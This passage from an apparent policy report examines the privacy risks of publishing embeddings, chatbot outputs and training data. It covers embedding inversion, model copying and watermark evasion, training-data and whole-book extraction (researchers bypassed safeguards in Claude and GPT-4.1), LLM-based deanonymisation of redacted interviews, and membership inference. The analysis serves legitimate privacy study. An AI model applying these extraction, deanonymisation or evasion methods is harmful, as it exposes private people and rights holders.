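Published embeddings can also be used to train a functional copy of the model that made them, though known attacks do not recover its weights. For *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) paid two AI companies, OpenAI and Cohere, to embed up to 8.7 million search queries and web passages. They then trained BERT, an older open language model, to produce a vector for each text pointing in the same direction as the original embedding. Embedding the texts cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. Training the larger copies cost about $198 each.

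The copies performed well but scored below the originals on a broad set of search tests from outside the training data. Cohere's model scored 52.8 out of 100 and its copy 47.1, while OpenAI's model scored 52.5 and its copy 46.7. The Cohere copy's score rose to 51.9 when it embedded only the search queries and the documents kept their original Cohere embeddings. Someone who downloaded a large file of embeddings could therefore search it almost as well with a cheap copy as with the paid service.

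Cohere had already published embeddings of the same web passages for researchers, and Tamber and colleagues point out that this gives copiers free training data. A mandate to publish embeddings of public text would do the same. It would save a copier less than $100 in fees, so it adds little risk for a model the developer already sells access to. The risk would be much larger for a model the developer keeps to itself, because the published embeddings would be a copier's only source of training data.

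Some providers try to detect copying with a watermark, a hidden pattern that a copy should inherit. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, describes an early scheme that slightly alters the embeddings of texts containing secret trigger words. Shetty showed that copiers could usually remove such marks by paraphrasing each text, embedding the paraphrases and averaging the results, since many paraphrases drop the trigger word. Shetty's replacement, WET, passes every embedding through a secret linear transformation. To check a suspect model, the provider reverses the transformation on that model's embeddings and compares the results with the original embeddings. In Shetty's tests, this identified copies almost perfectly, even after paraphrasing.

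A fixed file blocks the paraphrasing attack, because readers cannot request embeddings of new paraphrases. But a watermark only helps prove that someone copied the model, and the developer could do nothing with that proof if the mandate's licence allowed people to train on the file.

### Do the defences work?

Adding random noise appeared to protect against inversion with little loss of search quality. Morris and colleagues changed each number in GTR's embeddings by a random amount, typically about 0.01. This reduced vec2text's BLEU score, a measure of matching word sequences, to 13 per cent of its original value, and lowered search quality by about 2 per cent. Ten times as much noise made the embeddings almost useless for search.

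The attacker in that test had not prepared for noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why plain vec2text fails when the embedding service adds noise to every embedding it returns. The embedding of the hidden text and the embedding of each guess carry separate noise. As the guess improves, the real difference between them shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the corrections start to respond to the noise instead of the real difference.

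Their solution is to clean the embeddings first, with a network *h* that turns a noisy embedding *y* into an estimate of the clean one, *z*. Training such a network would normally require examples of *z*, which the attacker does not have. A result from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gets round this. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the embedding has *d* numbers, then on average

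|*h*(*y*) − *z*|² = |*h*(*y*) − *y*|² + 2σ² div *h*(*y*) − *d*σ²

where div *h* measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. The right-hand side does not contain *z*, so the attacker can minimise the error without ever seeing a clean embedding.

For GTR at the 0.01 noise level, this raised the BLEU score from 19 to 49 out of 100, compared with 63 for clean embeddings. The attack still scored 40 with twice the noise it had trained on. Wang and colleagues also found that ZSinvert had a word-overlap score of only 15 on noisy GTR embeddings, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 54. Some of this gap may exist because Zhang and colleagues let the attacker query the clean embedding model and Wang and colleagues did not. A noisy public file would often come from a model whose paid service still returns clean embeddings. An attacker could add noise to those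 and train on exact pairs of clean and noisy embeddings, so noise would probably protect the file even less than Wang and colleagues' results suggest.

Lower precision is simpler. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits and ran vec2text again on five collections of documents:

| Collection | BLEU at full precision | BLEU at 8 bits | Search score at full precision | Search score at 8 bits |
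|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| NFCorpus | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| SciFact | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

Rounding hardly changed search quality, but the inversion model had been trained only on full-precision embeddings, as in the first noise tests. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could round the training embeddings and the embedding of every guess in the same way. The rounded embedding also has more than enough room for the text, since 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take at most 480 bits and 768 numbers of 8 bits each hold 6,144.

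The same arithmetic makes shorter vectors an uncertain defence. OpenAI's newer embedding models let customers drop numbers from the end of each embedding, with some loss of search quality. The loss can be very small. Tamber and colleagues' copy of OpenAI's model averaged 53.8 across six search tests with 768 numbers and 53.3 with 3,072. The effect of shortening on inversion is unknown. Elaasar and Lopes found that exact recovery rose with embedding length across three models, but those models differ in many other ways, and the study did not test shortened versions of any of them.

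Transforming the embeddings before sharing them appears to work better. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports that its method cut vec2text's BLEU score from 52 to less than 3, while reducing the share of relevant documents found by about 1 per cent. This test, too, used standard vec2text. Vec2vec, which was designed to translate out of unfamiliar embedding spaces, would be a more demanding test.

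Releasing only averages, such as one embedding for every 100 documents, would hide most of the detail in any single document. Nobody seems to have measured how well inversion works on such averages. Users could no longer search for individual documents, though they could still study how topics change over time. Releasing averages of overlapping groups would undo the protection. If a publisher releases the average *m*₁₀₀ of 100 emails and later the average *m*₉₉ of the same group without one of them, anyone can calculate the removed email's embedding exactly as 100*m*₁₀₀ − 99*m*₉₉. Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect a release, is designed to prevent this kind of subtraction.

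### Public web pages and private emails

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to publish embeddings of ten million public web pages. Inverting the embeddings would mostly recover text that anyone can already read. The main exception is pages that their owners have since taken down, because traces of them could still be recovered from the file. The file would also reveal which pages the developer had chosen, since anyone could embed a page and look for a match. A developer might call that selection a trade secret, as xAI does with its data sources.

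The release could also help people attack other collections. An attacker could train vec2text on public pages paired with their embeddings, and it would then work on private databases that use the same embedding model. Again, the release saves the attacker little if the developer sells access to the model. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each at $35 in 2023.

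If a developer published the embeddings of ten million private emails, almost all the harm would come from the release itself, because a paid account lets a customer embed new text but gives no access to the embeddings of other people's emails. Many emails are short enough for close reconstruction, and search systems often split longer ones into passages, which makes each piece easier to recover. A colleague who suspected that an email announced someone's dismissal could test the suspicion without inversion, by embedding a few likely sentences and seeing whether any came unusually close to the email's embedding.

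Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings deserve the same precautions as the text behind them. Under a sharing mandate, the first question is therefore whether the developer could lawfully and safely publish the text itself. If so, publishing the embeddings adds little privacy risk. Otherwise, the embeddings are not safe to publish either, because no tested defence has held up well enough against an attacker who prepared for it.

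## What private text do released outputs contain?

A published set of chatbot conversations can expose private text that users typed or that the model memorised during training. For example, if a teacher pastes in a pupil's school report and asks for a reference letter, the conversation will contain the pupil's name and marks, and the letter will repeat some of them. If the letter also includes a paragraph from a stranger's website, the model probably memorised that paragraph during training. Publishing the conversations can therefore expose users, the people they write about, and anyone whose words were in the training data, including people who have never used a chatbot.

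### What makes a model memorise a passage

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a passage extractable if a model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the text that preceded it in the training data. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is" followed by a number, they prompt the model with those four words and check whether its most likely continuation is that number. They ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using passages from the models' training data.

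Repetition in the training data, larger models and longer prompts all made extraction more likely. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced those that appeared hundreds of times. A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65 per cent when given 450.

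These percentages are far too high for the training data as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole dataset. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports the same effects of repetition and size. It also reports that models memorise structurally complex text less readily when it is seldom repeated. *RECAP* (2025) reports a slight tendency for better-selling books to be easier to extract, perhaps because more copies and quotations of them are online.

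A model is much less likely to memorise a telephone number that appears on one obscure page than a software licence that appears on thousands, which gives private people some protection.

### Memorised, or just predictable?

A model can reproduce a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable enough. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) separate memorisation from prediction by comparing training passages with similar passages written after the model's training ended. They calculate the probability that the model will produce each passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is above a threshold set by the highest probabilities among the unseen passages.

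Comparing training passages with unseen ones matters most when the passages are short. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of Wikipedia passages from its training data. Cooper and colleagues put the rate for unseen passages at 1.84 per cent, so the model could have predicted about a quarter of the apparently memorised passages without memorising them. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so a match was much stronger evidence of memorisation.

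Probabilities also show how much memorised text is likely to come out. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

By this method, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 per cent of the book would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, even with the preceding text as a prompt. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing. A released file contains a fixed number of answers, so it will leave out much of what the model has memorised.

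### From licence texts to whole books

The first large extraction experiments recovered fragments of training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers generated 200,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and found entire software licences, along with the Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. They identified about 600 memorised examples by hand.

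In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200. The longest had over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 attack outputs they checked, 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal details such as telephone numbers and addresses. Chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. When given the beginnings of 1,000 passages it was known to have memorised, ChatGPT completed 3.5 per cent of them, while a related, less conversational model completed 75 per cent.

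In 2025, researchers recovered nearly complete books from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, from four models. They supplied only a short opening from each book and compared everything the model then wrote with the original. Their score is the share of the book that the model reproduced in the right order and almost word for word, counting only stretches of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

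| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Longest near-exact passage (words) | Cost of collecting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the table does not show which model memorised most.

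Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, partly because of the method. Each main run started at the beginning of the book, and the model usually followed the real text for part of the first chapter, then produced its own version with the same characters and plot. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue in every run. Ahmed and colleagues got more text from it when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. The 100-word minimum also excluded many shorter matches. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

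Some books are probably less well memorised. All four models failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, as they did with a control book published after their training. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised heavily, so an average book would presumably yield less text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) supports this. Most of the open models it tested had not memorised most of the books, although Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter novel almost in full.

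These experiments relied on questioning a live model, which is impossible with a released file. For a mandate that covers ordinary conversations, the relevant figure is how often models copy text when nobody is trying to make them.

### Copied text in a million ordinary answers

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as travel posts, tutorials and film reviews, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matching passages. Depending on the model, about 7 to 15 per cent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Strings this short can be stock phrases. Human writers copied less on similar tasks, except for some film reviewers who had plainly plagiarised other reviews.

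Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5 per cent of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000 characters, which is roughly a page of double-spaced text.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, could search the actual training data because they used three fully open models. They counted answers containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, or around 150 to 200 characters. Multiplying the rates from both studies by one million gives a rough idea of what a release would contain:

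| Type of match | Share of answers (%) | Expected number in one million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters found online, everyday writing tasks | about 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 characters found online, everyday writing tasks | about 0.01 | 100 |
| 50 tokens of training text, prompted with everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9 | 4,000–9,000 |
| 50 tokens of training text, prompted with sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8 | 14,000–28,000 |

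None of these rates comes from the kind of release a mandate would require. Aerni and colleagues also found a similar amount of overlap at 50 characters in about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The rates for longer strings come from their own tasks, which included no explicit requests for code. Their web text ended in March 2022, so they will have missed some copying. Barmina and colleagues tested base models, which have had no chat training. Chat training may reduce copying. Nasr and colleagues, using random prompts and no attack, found that only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's tokens belonged to copied 50-token passages. At 300 tokens an answer, that would be at most 1,200 such passages in a million answers.

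Neither of the studies behind the table counted the private details among these matches, so their number is unknown. The 16.9 per cent from the ChatGPT attack does not measure what happens in normal use. Much of the copied text is probably harmless. Six of the nine longest matches that Aerni and colleagues examined contained code, and another was from a Wikipedia article on black holes. The text in their study was also already online, so repeating it adds little privacy risk unless the owner has since taken it down. Their method could not detect private material that a developer had bought or collected from its own users, because that material would not be in a web archive.

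When Barmina and colleagues gave the models no prompt, between 1.9 and 41.4 per cent of outputs contained a 50-token match with the training data. Most matches were licences, code and other boilerplate, but some were passages that had appeared only once in that data. A file of loosely prompted text could therefore hold more copied material than a file of conversations.

A developer can reduce this risk before publication by searching its training data for text that appears in the outputs. Barmina and colleagues released a tool for this and used it on a 52-terabyte index. It would catch long copied passages but not paraphrases. For a model already on sale, publishing outputs adds fairly little risk from memorisation, because anyone with an account can already try to extract memorised text from the model, which usually works far better than reading a million ordinary answers.

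### What people tell chatbots

Users' own words are a bigger problem because, as with private emails, a paid account gives no access to other people's.

The best evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators gave free access to people who agreed to share what they wrote, then removed personal details with Presidio, an automatic tool from Microsoft. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) ran a different detector on a sample of 5,000 of WildChat's English conversations and still found personal details in more than 70 per cent of users' queries.

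That figure overstates the number of people exposed. Presidio counted names of organisations, and many of the personal names came from stories and may be fictional. It also mistook some code for web addresses. But some finds were serious, including a real passport number and access keys for online services. Presidio works largely by rules and often misses details in an unusual format.

Private details also turned up in unexpected places, including about 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of requests to edit code. People paste in whole emails, contracts and applications, which often concern someone else who never agreed to share anything. Publishing only the model's answers would not solve this, because a translated letter contains the same names as the original.

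Nearly 15 per cent of the queries touched on sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that detectors of personal details do not look for. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that free access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests, so WildChat could contain more of this material than average. But its users knew that their conversations would be shared. If a mandate later covered the logs of an ordinary chatbot, its customers would have had no such warning and might have been franker.

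### Naming people after redaction

Removing names does little to protect people's privacy if the remaining details identify them. Suppose that in a country of 60 million, one person in 10,000 keeps bees for a living, one in 1,000 lives on a certain island and one in 50 has written a book. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 0.12. A beekeeper on that island who mentions her book is therefore probably the only one, yet a redaction tool might find nothing to remove from her conversation.

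Investigators have long been able to identify the people behind anonymous text by hand, but language models with web search make it easy. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used such a model to identify the speakers in 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects, by matching the projects to publications. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection, as well as pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News.

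In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) found 43 likely matches in the full set of 1,250 interviews, or 3.4 per cent. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the matches against the true identities, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They had a model write realistic interviews based on web pages about 822 real people who had also described themselves on Reddit. The best models correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Three open models named 15 to 28 per cent without web search, using what they had learned in training.

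The models' confidence ratings also helped separate right guesses from wrong ones. For the six strongest set-ups, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked high-confidence. Someone working through a large file could therefore discard the less confident guesses without checking each one.

Wen and Li then tested several ways of editing the text on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved:

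| Treatment of the interviews | Average share of people correctly named (%) |
|---|---|
| No further editing | 75.1 |
| Masking names, places and similar terms with Presidio | 62.0 |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9 |
| Removing the phrases that had given people away in earlier attacks | 35.1 |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2 |

Public chat collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, usually mask text this way. The masking changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, and at least one model could still name the speaker in 85.3 per cent of the masked interviews. False details worked better, but they would also mislead researchers, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Instructing the models to respect privacy reduced the average to 21.6 per cent, but publishers can't rely on that because whoever downloads the file chooses the model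 and its instructions.

The test exaggerates the risk for a typical chatbot user. Everyone in it had a public profile, and an interview about someone's career reveals more than a request for a recipe. The risk is higher when a release links one person's conversations, since harmless details from different days can together identify that person. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which makes such links possible. Wrong guesses about who wrote a conversation can also do harm, because they attribute one person's private statements to someone else.

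Redaction that seems adequate at publication may also fail later. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, named 26.6 per cent of the people in the masked interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 79 per cent from the same text.

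## Can outsiders tell whose data a model was trained on?

An outsider may be able to work out that a record was in a model's training data even when nobody can get the model to reproduce it. Researchers call this membership inference. If a hospital trains a model only on the notes of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's notes were included also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Authors and auditors would like to use the same technique to show that a developer trained on a book or database without permission.

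### Two hypotheses about one record

Membership inference is a hypothesis test of whether a developer trained a model with or without a particular record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A challenger trains a model, flips a coin, and, depending on the result, gives the attacker either a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker studies the model and guesses which kind of record it is.

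In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record, here the average of −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so the attacker labels texts with a low loss as members of the training set. But a standard legal notice that wasn't in the training data may have a lower loss than a training document full of unusual names. One variant, Min-K%, averages −ln *p* over only the least likely tokens in the text, so that predictable tokens don't lower the average.

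A better correction is to subtract the loss of a reference model, a similar model whose training data did not include the text, from the target model's loss. If the target model's loss on a letter is 2.0 and the reference model's is 2.3, the target predicts the letter better than the letter's difficulty alone would suggest.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, also measures how unusual such a gap is. The attacker trains many models, some with the letter and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses. The score is

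Λ = *p*(observed loss | trained with the letter) / *p*(observed loss | trained without it)

If the losses average 2.1 for models trained with the letter and 2.3 for models trained without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, a loss of 2.0 is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely from a model trained with the letter. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less computation and needs only the models trained without the letter.

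### Why false alarms matter so much

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object that averages like this can hide an attack's complete failure to identify members with confidence. Their loss attack on an image classifier guessed membership correctly 60 per cent of the time, but among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest losses, where the attack was most confident, only 48 per cent were members. The attack was good at recognising images the model had not seen but useless for showing that a particular image was in the training data.

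"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of training examples the attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging only, say, 0.1 per cent of examples that were not in the training data. At that false-positive rate, the loss attack identified no training examples. LiRA identified about ten times as many as earlier attacks did at low false-positive rates.

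The false-positive rate has to be low because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker has a million candidate records, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, are members. An attack that identifies 5 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate correctly flags 500 records. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 non-members, so fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged records are members. If it identified the same 500 members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, it would flag only 99 non-members, and about 83 per cent of the flagged records would be members.

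The attack is more reliable when the attacker already has good reason to suspect a particular record. If half of the candidates were members, even the version with the 1 per cent false-positive rate would be right 83 per cent of the time. A colleague who suspects that one person's data was used may therefore learn more than a company screening a million strangers.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision, the share of records it flags as training data that were actually used in training, falls from near-perfect to much lower levels when few of the tested records were in the training data and the developer has taken standard steps against overfitting. It recommends LiRA for ranking records in an audit, because the order of the scores is still informative.

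### Do the attacks work on language models?

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. These open models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with separate training and test portions, so the researchers knew which texts the models had seen. Of the seven sources tested, only the code site GitHub yielded an AUC of 0.6 or higher for any attack. On the Pile as a whole, the best result against the largest model was 0.558.

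Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. First, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, mostly only once, so each document affects the model only slightly. Attacks worked better on models that had been trained on their data several times. Second, members and non-members are hard to tell apart because people quote and copy one another. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in the "unseen" Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, and for GitHub the figure was 76.9 per cent.

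Other researchers had reported AUCs that sometimes reached about 0.8 or higher. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) traced many of these successes to faulty test sets, which treated older texts as members of the training data and texts published after the model's training as non-members. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using only word counts, without running any language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, mainly by relying on years such as 2014 and 2023. On a set of books it reached 0.94, helped by words such as "didn" and "wasn", because the formatting of contractions had changed. When the researchers ran established and newer attacks on a randomly divided set, none did significantly better than chance.

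Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the supposed members in WikiMIA with old Wikipedia passages that the model had never trained on. Min-K% still separated them from the newer passages with an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the age of the text.

These results left open whether stronger attacks would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained for one pass through a suitably large dataset. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter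 model to 0.797. For many individual texts, changing only the order of the training data could reverse the result.

The attacks in these studies range from free to extremely expensive, and their results are consistent once we account for that difference. Training on an example once leaves a trace in the model, but finding it requires reference models that few attackers could afford to train.

Attacks that take little compute still perform at about chance on a fair test. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the date problem by using a Pythia model saved partway through training. The members were texts the model had already been trained on, and the non-members were texts that came later in the same shuffled training data. Across six attacks and five model sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance.

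Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, report much better results for SimMIA, an attack that needs only a model's text. It prompts the model for the next word at every point in a passage and measures how close the outputs are to the real words. Its average AUC on WikiMIA was above 0.7, but counting words gives 0.99 on the same test set. On GitHub code from a second collection, SimMIA scored between 0.81 and 0.86, and the word-counting classifier of Meeus and colleagues had scored 0.86 on the same version of the collection. Yi and Li's new test set for commercial models has the same weakness, because it compares events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025. These tests therefore cannot show whether SimMIA works.

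### What one exposure leaves behind

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair into the training data, chosen at random with equal odds. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model from the same stage without the insertions. This gave the researchers a nearly ideal reference model, closer than any real attacker could expect to have.

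Among the 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner in 85.4 per cent of cases. Even so, an attack using the ideal reference caught only 3.8 per cent of members (documents the model was trained on) at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. If 0.2 per cent of the candidates were members, more than 99 in 100 of the documents it flagged would be false positives. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share of members caught to 8.8 per cent. Without a reference model, no attack caught more than 1.6 per cent.

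Some documents were much easier to detect. When the researchers set a separate threshold for short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, they caught 52 per cent of the posts used in training at the same false-positive rate. Repetition in training also made documents easier to detect. For scientific papers, the share caught rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 14 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, although the groups of repeated papers were small. Later chat training gave little protection, as 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

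### From one document to a whole collection

An author usually wants to know whether a developer used a body of work, which is easier to determine than whether it used one page, because small effects add up across documents while random variation partly cancels. In the OLMo experiment, the average effect was 0.71 times the standard deviation between pairs. Averaging *n* pairs divides that standard deviation by √*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the average effect must be about 2.49 times the reduced standard deviation. This requires *n* to be at least (2.49/0.71)², or about 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough.

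The number depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | not reported |
| Published version from before the training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data and method, different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Nearly ideal reference | 0.767 | 13 |

Maini and colleagues developed a test called dataset inference for disputes between authors and developers. The author supplies published passages and comparable passages that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party obtains the model's losses on both sets and calculates scores from many membership attacks. It uses half of the passages to learn which attacks are informative for this kind of writing, then applies a statistical test to the other half. With about 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training text from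 unseen text in every part of the Pile, with *p*-values below 0.1. When both sets were unseen, the *p*-values were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, since a well-calibrated test would flag one innocent developer in ten.

The unseen passages also have to be comparable to the passages being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts. The model had been trained on neither, but the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Most of the inserted text was scientific, so the model had become better at scientific papers in general. Testing more papers would not remove this error.

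Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on ordinary text. Proof requires a known false-positive rate, and measuring it would mean retraining the model without the disputed work. They think comparing the work with its unpublished drafts is a poor substitute for retraining, because publication changes what others write. Reviewers and readers quote and discuss a published novel, so a model could predict its text better than that of its drafts even if the developer had left the book out of the training data.

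Their objection seems decisive for a court that needs proof, but less so for an auditor deciding where to look next. They also suggest ways around it. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online. If the publisher later ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss, and the model was never trained on the chosen one, the probability that it lands in the top *k* is at most *k* in a billion. Treating a place in the top 1,000 as evidence of training would therefore give a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. This works only for articles that haven't been published yet. For older work, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word.

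### What would a mandated release supply?

Most of these attacks require the model to score a text the attacker chooses, which a fixed file cannot do. A file of chatbot answers with log-probabilities contains scores for those answers, but not for a novel or medical record that is not in the file.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would a file of outputs supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or Min-K% | The model's log-probabilities for the text in question | Only for texts in the file |
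| Reference comparison or LiRA | The same, plus one or more models trained without the text | No |
| SimMIA | Up to 100 sampled words at each position in the text | No |
| Dataset inference | Losses on many passages and on comparable unseen ones | Only if the file includes both sets |

By Yi and Li's formula, SimMIA at full strength would need about 6,200 sampled words to test a 32-word passage, and the attacker would have to get them from a live service. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) report in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that even with paid access, GPT-5 and Claude return no probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

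A file of embeddings would not show which documents the developer had trained on. Synthetic datasets, however, may contain traces of particular records if the model that generated them was trained or prompted to imitate those records.

The small public "analog" that Upadhyay and colleagues propose would be much more useful to an attacker, who could score any text with its weights and use its training scripts to build good reference models. Membership attacks tend to be weaker on smaller models, which offers some protection, but the analog could still expose records that appear many times in the data it shares with the large model.

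A rule requiring developers to release only outputs would therefore be a poor way for authors to find out whose work had been used. It would help mainly when an output contained a long copied passage. To use dataset inference, authors would need the developer to score their passages on request or let a third party do so.

### A model can pass one test and fail the other

Hayes and colleagues found little connection between a model's resistance to membership inference and whether it will repeat its training data, though developers sometimes treat the first as evidence about the second. Of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of those 713.

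The reverse can happen too, as Liu and colleagues show. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a model would produce a passage without having trained on it, and *p*₁ the probability after training. Membership inference depends on how much larger *p*₁ is than *p*₀, while extraction depends only on *p*₁. If training raises the probability of a secret code from one in a billion to one in a million, the thousandfold increase makes membership easy to detect, but extraction would still take around a million attempts. If training raises the probability of a famous paragraph from 50 to 55 per cent, membership is hard to detect, but extraction takes about two attempts.

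Differential privacy has the same gap, because it limits the effect of any one record on the model. A setting called ε controls the strength of the limit, and smaller values are stricter. In the simplest form of the guarantee, Liu and colleagues use the bound

*p*₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*₀)

With ε = 1, the probability of a secret with a *p*₀ of one in a billion stays below three in a billion, which is excellent protection, but that of a passage with a *p*₀ of 50 per cent may rise to 73 per cent. The protection therefore fails for text that is already predictable. This matters more for copyright than for privacy, though a predictable passage, such as a form letter with one sensitive line, can still be private.

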